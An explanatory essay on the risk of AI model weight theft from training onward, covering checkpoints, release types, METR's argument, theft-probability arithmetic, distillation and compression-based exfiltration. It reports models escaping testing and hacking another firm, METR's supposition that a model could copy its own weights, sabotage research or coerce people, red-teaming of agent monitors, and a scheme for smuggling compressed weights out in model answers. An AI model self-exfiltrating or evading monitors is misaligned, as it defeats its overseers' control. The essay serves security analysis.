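# Why the risk of model theft begins with training and not with public release

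## Model weights and the stages of a model's life

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get their abilities from their weights, which are very long lists of numbers. Engineers write the program that trains and runs a model, but the program works out the weights from data during training. The developer stores the weights in files, and anyone who obtains those files and has enough computing power can run the model. Model theft means taking these files without the developer's permission.

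Developers have good reason to guard against model theft. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. The most capable models may also help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. Much of the debate about such models concerns whether companies should release them to outside users, and after what tests. But the weight files exist well before any release, and some belong to models that no outsider will ever use.

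### Numbers in a file

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

During training, the program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts the weights and biases in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The term "weights" usually includes the biases, and the American research organisation RAND (2024) uses it that way in its study of how to protect them. OpenAI defines weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure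 for advanced AI*.

Weight files can be large, and RAND cites an estimate that puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in the terabytes. RAND counts this size as a help to defenders because it slows a thief down and produces network traffic they can look for. It isn't much of an obstacle to someone with physical access to the machine, since a portable drive holds several terabytes. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

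A developer can keep a model's weights encrypted in storage, but the chips that run the model need the unencrypted numbers. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls weights "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". It adds that they are harder to protect than other valuable software because they must be kept available online.

Running a model is far cheaper than making one. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the files. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, which at RAND's price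 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A model of this size won't run on a laptop, so the thief must own or rent servers with specialised chips, which companies routinely rent out.

### From the first training run to storage

When a developer trains a large model whose weights it means to keep private, the weights start out as more or less random numbers. In pre-training, the long first phase, the developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months while the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The weights improve gradually, with no single moment at which they become a working model.

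Chips fail during a run that long, and a crash could wipe out weeks of work. So the training software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, usually with the extra data it needs to resume from that point. By the middle of pre-training, the current weights are in the training cluster's memory and a series of older copies is in storage. Few people need access to any of them. The training software reads and writes the files, and a small team must be able to restart the run, move data and repair the cluster.

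OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes how the company limits access to the supercomputers on which it trains its models. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, researchers there get temporary permissions limited to what their work requires, and the company has built special controls for unreleased weights. At least one leading developer therefore treats a model as a target for theft before its release.

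Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but usually no training in refusing harmful requests. In post-training, developers teach the model to refuse such requests and build much of its skill at particular tasks. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a scoring process rewards the better attempts. Collecting those attempts requires running the model, so post-training puts working copies on more machines. Developers also alternate between training and testing, which produces multiple candidate versions of the model.

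Outside testers often see several of these versions. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, collects examples from developers' documents. Microsoft's testers spent several weeks on multiple checkpoints of GPT-5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to its first checkpoint of the same model on July 10, 2025, four weeks before release. Testers rarely receive a checkpoint's files. They send questions to the developer's servers, where the weights stay, and receive answers. Testers often share a single connection to those servers, with a cap on how much each can use it, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

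By this time the developer's own staff are probably using the model too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that this internal deployment can last weeks or months. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are usually used internally for months before release. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. That period starts earlier, at the end of pre-training, when the developer has a base model but not yet a product. It is more relevant to theft because a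 base model is already worth stealing.

Internal deployment greatly increases the number of people and programs that can use the model, but it need not increase the number that can copy it. An engineer who asks the model to fix some code doesn't need its files, and RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require full read access to its weights. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that passes text in and out and makes bulk copying difficult. Whether a company has done this matters more than how many of its staff have a login. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists unreleased weights among the high-value targets for foreign spies.

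Public release multiplies the copies again. To serve millions of people, a developer loads the weights onto many servers, often in several data centres, and some of those may belong to another company. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, rents out access to models from many developers. It runs them in Amazon's cloud, in accounts that the developers can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Customers still don't need the files, but the host's engineers now need some access to the machines, as do the developer's, and the safety of the weights depends on both companies. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding an extra copy with weaker protection than the main one.

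Developers eventually retire a model when a newer one replaces it, but a retired model can remain in use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026, yet paying subscribers can still use it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists, and to do the same from then on for models in significant internal use. The reasons it gives include research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models have interests of their own. Keeping the weights means that someone has to guard them indefinitely, although a stored copy is easier to secure when no server is running it and only archivists and the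 occasional researcher need access.

The promise doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints or abandoned experiments, so a developer can delete those. Deleting them ends the theft risk if the developer also deletes every backup and nobody has already taken a copy.

### Three meanings of "release"

News reports use the word "release" for arrangements that put the weights in very different places.

In a limited release, the developer chooses which organisations may use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported that an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day the programme began. This security failure was less serious than theft of the weights, because a developer can cut off an intruder who is only using the model. A partner may also hold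 a copy of the model on its own premises. The o3 weights in the briefcases went to a partner, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running the model on its own supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network.

When most companies release a model publicly, they let anyone who signs up use it through an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The weights stay with the developer and its hosts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

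An open-weight release publishes the files for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Theft is then no longer an issue because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies no longer has any value. The other dangers of a capable model in the wrong hands remain, and the developer can't recall the files.

Models that nobody outside the developer can use are at the opposite extreme from open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as an example. Such a model has no release date in any of the three senses, but its weights are still stored on a disk somewhere.

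### Limits on use and limits on taking

Developers protect models in two ways that are easy to confuse. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a model they are allowed to use. They include filters that block dangerous requests or answers, monitoring for abuse, account bans, and refusals the model learns in post-training. Security limits who can take the model, through encryption, tight permissions, separated networks, data centre guards and staff checks. RAND grades this security on a five-level scale.

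Most deployment safeguards work because requests pass through a computer that the developer or its host controls. Amazon, for example, keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps the traffic that a classifier has flagged. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from that rule, and anyone can run those models elsewhere anyway, where Amazon cannot monitor their use.

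If a customer asks a hosted model to help break into a water company's control system, a filter may block the request. If the filter misses it, the model may still refuse, and if the customer keeps trying, the monitoring system may flag the account and the developer may close it. If the same person instead steals the weights and runs the model on a rented server, the filter can't block the request, because it is a separate program that is still on the developer's machines. The developer also has no traffic to monitor and no account to close.

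Of a model's safeguards, only the trained refusals are stolen with the weights, because post-training builds them into the weights themselves. These refusals don't last long after a theft. Bengio and colleagues report that people with access to a model's weights can undo its safety training by fine-tuning it further. A thief who took a checkpoint from before post-training would probably have no refusals to remove.

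Security against theft does not stop a paying customer from getting the hosted model to help with a crime, so a developer also needs protection against misuse, such as filters and account bans. Those can wait until the model has users. Protection against theft must be in place when the training software saves its first useful checkpoint, and it must last until someone deletes the final copy.

Many safety policies centre on a release gate, a rule that a model may not be released until it has passed certain tests or has certain safeguards in place. If a company tests and safeguards a model only just before release, it leaves uncovered the risk that someone steals the model earlier, starting in training.

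## The argument that possession creates the risk

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay METR published on January 17, 2025, argues that a powerful model can endanger everyone as soon as its developer possesses it. The essay criticises relying on tests that developers run just before release, a practice METR itself took part in. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the American government, describes evaluating systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, typically before the public could use them.

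### METR's reasoning

The essay starts with the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers. Many of these policies focus on pre-deployment testing, which requires the developer to make sure that a model is safe and that the developer's security is good enough before the model is released to the public. METR compares this with product testing in other industries. Carmakers crash-test cars, toy makers check for choking hazards, and medical device makers run clinical trials. These products mainly endanger their users, so testing them before they go on sale is early enough. METR accepts that the same approach would make sense for AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

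METR argues that a powerful model can also harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights and do harm with them. Employees could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended. METR suggests that such a model might sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's machines, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it, and that dangers of this kind could arise even during training. Tests shortly before release come too late to prevent these harms.

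Events have since confirmed part of this premise. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes from internal testing at both companies. These incidents show that a model can do damage outside a company that is only testing it, although none of them involved someone stealing a model.

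METR compares models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before anyone deploys the results. The comparison works for timing but is less exact in other ways. Copying a weight file, unlike stealing nuclear material, leaves nothing missing from the inventory, which if anything strengthens METR's case for early protection.

The argument also depends on the word "powerful". METR has in mind models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. Stealing a weaker model may hurt the developer's business without endangering the public. Possession therefore creates a public risk only if the model can cause serious harm, and the developer often can't tell whether it can until someone tests it.

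### What remains after training stops

METR makes its most specific point about theft in a footnote, where it calls training "much less reversible" than public or internal use. If a company takes a model off its public API, malicious customers can no longer use it. If the company also stops its staff from using the model, the risks of internal use end too. Stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights stay on disk.

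The footnote doesn't mention deleting the weights, but a company that has just paid for a training run will seldom want to delete them, and Anthropic has promised to preserve many of its models. Developers tend to keep the files even after they stop using a model, and they cannot reverse a theft once someone has a copy.

METR therefore advises developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before many employees start using the model. It also recommends that companies secure their weights against theft "before developing even more powerful models". That moves the deadline for security from a model's release to the start of its training.

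METR also calls for better monitoring of internal use, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and published policies on how a company decides to scale up its models and disclose dangerous abilities. It doesn't ask developers to reveal everything, and it compares disclosing dangerous abilities to handling a newly found software flaw, which responsible researchers don't publicize immediately.

METR still considers tests before release probably necessary. They can prevent outsiders from using a model's API for cybercrime, for example, or from spreading knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction. But METR has since extended its work to systems inside the companies. According to its list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. In October METR reported a similar exercise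 at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Because the exercises mostly concerned the monitoring of AI agents, they don't measure how easily a thief could take the weights, but they give some reason to doubt that a model is safe merely because it hasn't been released.

### Adding up the risk over a model's life

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much a decision about release can change. Suppose that at each stage of a model's life there is some monthly rate of theft, r, and that the stage lasts t months. The chance that someone steals the weights at least once is

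P = 1 − exp(−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + r₃t₃ + …))

This formula comes from dividing a stage into very short intervals. The chance that nobody steals the weights in an interval of length d is about 1 − rd, and multiplying these chances over the whole stage gives exp(−rt). The model avoids theft only if nobody steals the weights in any stage, so the chances for the stages multiply and their exponents add. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one theft.

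The table applies the formula to three possible histories of the same model, each lasting 31 months. The rates are invented only to show how the sum works.

| Stage | Released after internal use | Release blocked, internal use continues | Stored straight after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 months at 0.2% | 4 months at 0.2% | 4 months at 0.2% |
| Internal use | 3 months at 0.5% | 15 months at 0.5% | none |
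| Public use | 12 months at 1% | none | none |
| Storage | 12 months at 0.1% | 12 months at 0.1% | 27 months at 0.1% |
| Sum of rate × months | 15.5% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Chance of theft, P | 14.4% | 9.1% | 3.4% |

In the first history, about 2.3 percentage points of the 14.4 percent chance of theft arise before release, and the rest arises during the year of public use. A release gate that blocks the model cuts the chance to 9.1 percent, even if the staff go on using the model for another year. If the company puts the model into storage straight after training, the chance falls to 3.4 percent. On these numbers, storing an unreleased model instead of using it reduces the risk slightly more than keeping it for internal use instead of releasing it.

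A release gate can't guarantee that the risk stays below a given level. By the time the company decides whether to release a model, the model has already been through training and internal use, and the risk during those months depended on the company's security at the time. If an intelligence agency targets the company and every rate is ten times higher, the chance of theft before release is about 21 percent, however strict the release tests are. To cap the risk, the company needs to limit the rate of theft, starting with the first checkpoint worth stealing.

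Nobody knows the true rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If developers had by then kept 20 valuable models for two years each (480 model-months), and every theft came to light, the chance of seeing no thefts would be below 5 percent at any monthly rate above about 0.6 percent. Seeing none would still be consistent with the invented rates for training and internal use. Not every theft comes to light, however, because a victim may not notice the copying or may not disclose it. The same report mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems.

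The formula also treats the risk in each month as independent of earlier months, but an intruder who breaks into the network during training may wait and copy the finished model months later. The formula would count this as a theft during internal or public use, even though security failed during training. Blocking the release might not prevent such a theft, since the intruder could still copy the files.

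Finally, P measures only the chance of theft, not the harm. A checkpoint from the first week of training is worth far less than the finished model. A full estimate of the theft risk would multiply each month's rate by the harm a thief could do with that month's weights. This weighting matters most during training, when the model changes fastest.

### More copies and more attention

The invented rates make public use the most dangerous stage, and there are good reasons to expect that. A theft rate depends on how often someone makes a serious attempt and how likely each attempt is to succeed, and release can raise both. For example, a rate of 1 percent a month could mean one attempt every six months, each with a 6 percent chance of success.

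Serving a model to customers can raise the chance that a theft succeeds, because it puts the weights in more places. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run a model, describes how companies serve customers from rented chips, shared data centres and sites in different regions. The paper also points out that the weights in use stay the same over millions of requests. That could help a thief who can only take a little data at a time, because pieces copied months apart still fit together. During training, the weights in memory change at every step, although the saved checkpoints don't.

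This is a strong objection to the claim that release hardly affects theft, but the risk can still start earlier, since a higher rate during public use doesn't reduce the earlier rates to zero. The difference between internal and public use also need not be large, because a developer that runs thousands of AI agents for its own research may need many servers for them, perhaps in several data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts the protection of weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, so a company should not assume that its training cluster is safe from them.

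Potential thieves also learn from a release what is worth stealing. Customers and reviewers soon find out what a new model does best, and a rival can then decide whether to try to steal it. METR concedes in a footnote that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security. In the example above, if secrecy cut the number of serious attempts from one every six months to one every five years, the rate would fall from 1 percent a month to 0.1 percent, even if the company's defences did not improve.

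Secrecy offers little protection, however, against employees, contractors and cloud company staff who know about a model before its launch. In 2024 the American Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Spies who have recruited an insider or who read the company's email will also know about the model. The developer of an unreleased model has most reason to fear theft by these insiders and spies.

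A secret can also get out overnight, and a company that has relied on secrecy may then face more theft attempts long before it can improve its defences.

METR also argues that developers who build models in secret and announce them only at release expose the public to risks it does not know about and has not agreed to. Its example is an image generator without the usual safeguards, which can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be more sceptical of the pictures they see. Secrecy may therefore reduce theft but leave outsiders less prepared for misuse. METR suggests that companies publish their policies and the main dangers without revealing everything about the model.

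### Copying a model through its answers

The release date matters much more for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Most rivals cannot see those answers before release.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from the models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies sent some requests directly to the developers' APIs and others through cloud providers or through resellers that hid who the customer was. They say the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared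 them among their staff. These routes give access to a model's outputs but not its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for three of the six. The company counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. This kind of copying plainly starts with a model's release. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

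These accounts come from parties to the dispute, and some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. It also notes that the agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns but do not allege that it directed them. These disputes do not change the fact that anyone using this method needs access to a model's outputs.

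Distillation also weakens METR's point about reversibility, because withdrawing a model from its API doesn't end every risk that public access created. Distillers lose access to new answers but can keep training on those they already have.

Distilling a model still differs from stealing its weights, which gives the thief all of the model's abilities at once. The distiller must already have a model to improve and enough chips to train it, and Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios. The developer can also respond while distillation is under way, by closing accounts or, as the agencies recommend, by subtly altering the model's answers to suspected distillers. It can do neither to a thief who runs the weights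 on private servers.

If a rival can get much of what it wants through a subscription, it has less reason to steal the model. Conversely, a developer that withholds a model, or gets better at blocking distillation, may push a determined rival towards theft. A release gate could therefore raise the rate of theft for the models it holds back. No public evidence shows how strong this effect is, but the other rates in the table may not stay the same after a decision to block release.

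Developers also distil their own models, which Anthropic describes as a routine way to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A smaller model in public use may therefore have gained some of its abilities from a large model that the public never uses, and the smaller model's weights are easier to steal. Whether the developer has then "released" the large model depends partly on how the word is defined.

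### Stolen models lose value

AI improves quickly, so a stolen model soon falls behind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, matching a stolen model two years after the theft would take an eighth of the computing power needed at the time of the theft, so a rival might prefer to train its own. Theft from storage late in a model's life could therefore seem a minor concern.

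For commercial and strategic advantage, this is largely right. But it makes the months before release more important, because that is when the model is newest. Suppose the damage from a theft halves every eight months after training ends. In the first history in the table, training and internal use account for about 15 percent of the total when the monthly rates are added up. Weighting each month's rate by the damage a theft would do raises their share to about 26 percent. This assumes that checkpoints from the training run are as valuable as the finished model. If they are worth half as much on average, the share is still about 22 percent.

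Other dangers don't decline in this way. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models appear. A stolen copy would add less to the danger if defences improved or the same help became available elsewhere. A model that can do much of the work of AI research may also lose its value more slowly, since a thief with enough chips could use it to develop a successor.

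### Stealing methods before there are weights

The risk may also begin before training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. These insights include new architectures, ways of choosing training data, and methods for improving a model after its main training run. A company may develop them long before it uses them in a large model, and a rival can steal them in the meantime.

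Ideas of this kind are often harder to protect than weights. Researchers carry them in their heads and write them down in code, documents and messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways attackers could obtain them. Some of the 20 experts at a workshop the group ran in 2025 said that even an important insight could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The group's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems have all of it. Against the most capable states, a company might also have to isolate its facilities and restrict its researchers' travel, which could take years of preparation and require government help.

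A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, without further research. A thief who steals a training method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but can apply the method to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen that technique before its publication would not have had a working model, but could have made every later model much more useful. A thief without the means to apply a method could sell it to someone who has them.

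In some respects, then, a method may be worth more than any single model. This counts against any policy that assumes a company has nothing to protect before training. Protecting the weights early is still no less urgent, partly because the two kinds of theft overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone with access to the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. They therefore treat good security for the weights as part of protecting the methods, along with further measures.

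### The claim that survives

These objections show that release makes a substantial difference to the risk of theft, and METR's essay doesn't claim otherwise. Release can multiply the places where the weights could be stolen, attract people who would not otherwise have tried to steal them, and open the model to distillation. A developer that keeps a dangerous model unreleased may avoid a large part of the risk, especially if it also stops using the model.

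The claim that the risk of theft begins with training holds as long as it is about the model's weights. The developer's later choices about copies, hosts, secrecy, storage and deletion determine how large the risk becomes. How early in training it becomes serious depends on how soon a checkpoint is good enough to be worth stealing.

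## The Llama 3 training run: checkpoints as copies that can be stolen

The training run for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, shows how many copies training can leave behind. Meta kept the finished weights private until July 2024, when it published them and made stealing them unnecessary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives details of the run that developers of closed models rarely share.

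### Failures and saved copies

Meta pre-trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, with eight chips in each server. During one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance and updates. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because the chips worked in sync, one broken chip could force the entire job to restart from the last checkpoint.

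Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in those 54 days. Automatic systems handled the other stops, and more than 90 percent of the time went to useful training. To handle those stops, the software needed standing permission to read and write the model's checkpoints, so a thief who took over such software could copy them without having to trick an employee.

Meta kept its checkpoints in Tectonic, a storage system with 240 petabytes of space across 7,500 servers. At each save, every chip wrote its own part of the model, between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes, and these bursts briefly saturated the system. Meta tried to shorten the pauses in training and to save more often, so that each failure would lose less work.

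Some simple arithmetic shows why frequent failures force frequent saving. Suppose that each save costs c seconds, that the software saves every T seconds, and that a failure comes every m seconds on average. A failure destroys about T/2 seconds of work, so the fraction of time lost is roughly

c/T + T/(2m)

This is smallest when T = √(2cm). If a save takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), a run that fails every 2.8 hours should save about every 13 minutes. If it fails every 18 minutes, the best interval drops to about 4 minutes.

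*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a failure interrupted Meta's training on about 100,000 chips every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. The researchers therefore divided the chips into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of chips and a complete copy of the training state. When a chip fails, only its replica stops. It then fetches the current state from the memory of the healthy replicas, which carry on training. This raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

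The new system still writes a full checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. This is a longer interval than the formula gives, because most recoveries no longer need the stored file. Instead, Meta keeps 10 to 20 complete live copies spread over several buildings, and the machines routinely send one another the model's full state. Large transfers of weights are therefore normal inside such a cluster, so a defender probably has a better chance of noticing a theft where data leaves it.

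ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, instead saves copies within its training cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes machines that save their parts of the model in their own memory and on their own disks, and send backups to other machines in the cluster. The system can save at every training step while slowing the run by less than 0.9 percent. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping small records of recent changes in the memory of nearby machines and full copies in remote storage. In any of these designs, a thief who breaks into one training machine gets only a fragment of a large model. The remote store is a more convenient target because it holds all the fragments.

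### Sizes and transfer times

Developers commonly use 2 bytes for each weight when they run a model, so the 405 billion weights of Llama 3 405B take up 810 gigabytes. A checkpoint that can resume training is much larger because it also stores data from the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. For each weight, the optimiser keeps a more precise copy (4 bytes) and two running averages of recent adjustments (4 bytes each). With the original 2 bytes, that makes 14 bytes per weight, or about 5.7 terabytes for the whole model. The optimiser's 12 bytes per weight match Wan and colleagues' rule of thumb that the common Adam optimiser needs six times as much memory as the weights.

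| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumable checkpoint (14 bytes per weight) | 5.7 TB | 12.6 hours | 52.5 days |
| Weights only (2 bytes per weight) | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |
| Weights only (4 bits per weight) | 203 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |

A thief who wants to run or fine-tune the model needs only the weights, since fine-tuning can start with a fresh optimiser. The full checkpoint is useful mainly to someone who wants to continue the original run from exactly where it stopped.

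Models have grown since 2024, but their files have not always grown too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, about four times as many as Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek uses only 4 bits for most of them, so the whole model takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, about the same as Llama 3 405B. Resumable checkpoints can still be much larger. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion weights, whose checkpoint would need 28 terabytes at 14 bytes per weight.

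Inside the data centre, Tectonic could sustain 2 terabytes per second, enough to write a full Llama 3 checkpoint in about three seconds. The size of the weights protects them only if the link out of the data centre is slow or someone is monitoring it.

### Compression

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much protection the size of the weights still gives if a thief compresses them first. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models must work immediately, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some further training. The researchers therefore compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, much further than usual, repaired them, and measured their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

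| Model | Bits per weight | Size compared with original | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 100% | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 13% | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 7% | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 4% | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 100% | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 19% | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 14% | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 9% | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when the group shrank it to about a fourteenth of its size. The repair used a billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the model's original training. To check that the repair had not simply retaught the model everything, the group gave the same training to a network with random weights, which scored no better than guessing.

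The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at about a tenth of its size. But its repair used only a twentieth as many tokens, so the experiment can't show whether larger models lose more from compression or this one just needed more repair. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test the compressed model's capabilities.

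The group also estimated how much compression would shorten a theft. In its scenario, an intruder has already reached the unencrypted weights of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and smuggles them out inside the answers that the model's servers send to customers. If the service produces text and images, the theft would take about 118 days without compression and under 4 days with 32-fold compression, under the group's assumptions. With a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from 89 percent to 99.6 percent. If the service produces only text, compression cuts the time from 6,000 days to 188 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. Compression therefore matters most when the developer has already limited how fast data can leave the servers.

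These figures are rough. Compressing a model 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, slightly below the level at which the 1.5B model lost 8 points. The estimate also assumes that the daily chance of detection doesn't depend on how much the thief sends. If Llama 3 405B could be compressed to 1.15 bits per weight as well as the 1.5B model was, it would fit into 58 gigabytes. Sending it would take 8 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 13 hours at 10 megabits per second.

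The smuggling scenario depends on a model that already has many users. A training cluster has no stream of answers to customers in which a thief could hide the weights, so its owner can limit outgoing traffic much more strictly. At 1 megabit per second, transferring the full 810 gigabytes would take 75 days, although the 58-gigabyte version would take only five and a half. In this respect, an unreleased model is easier to protect if the developer sets such a limit.

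Brown and colleagues tested three defences, including training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. This would address the weakness that *CloakLM* points out in models that stay the same over millions of requests. But they found an easy way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

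The most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the group could still read the code perfectly after further training. The group didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it could help a developer prove that a model is stolen and identify which copy leaked.

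### When a checkpoint becomes worth stealing

A checkpoint from the first hours of pre-training is useless to a thief. How quickly later ones gain value depends on what the thief wants. A rival who wants to save money can value a checkpoint by the computing time it took to produce. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training the model took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which cost about $360,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The full run covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so a checkpoint from the halfway point would have saved a thief about $2.7 million.

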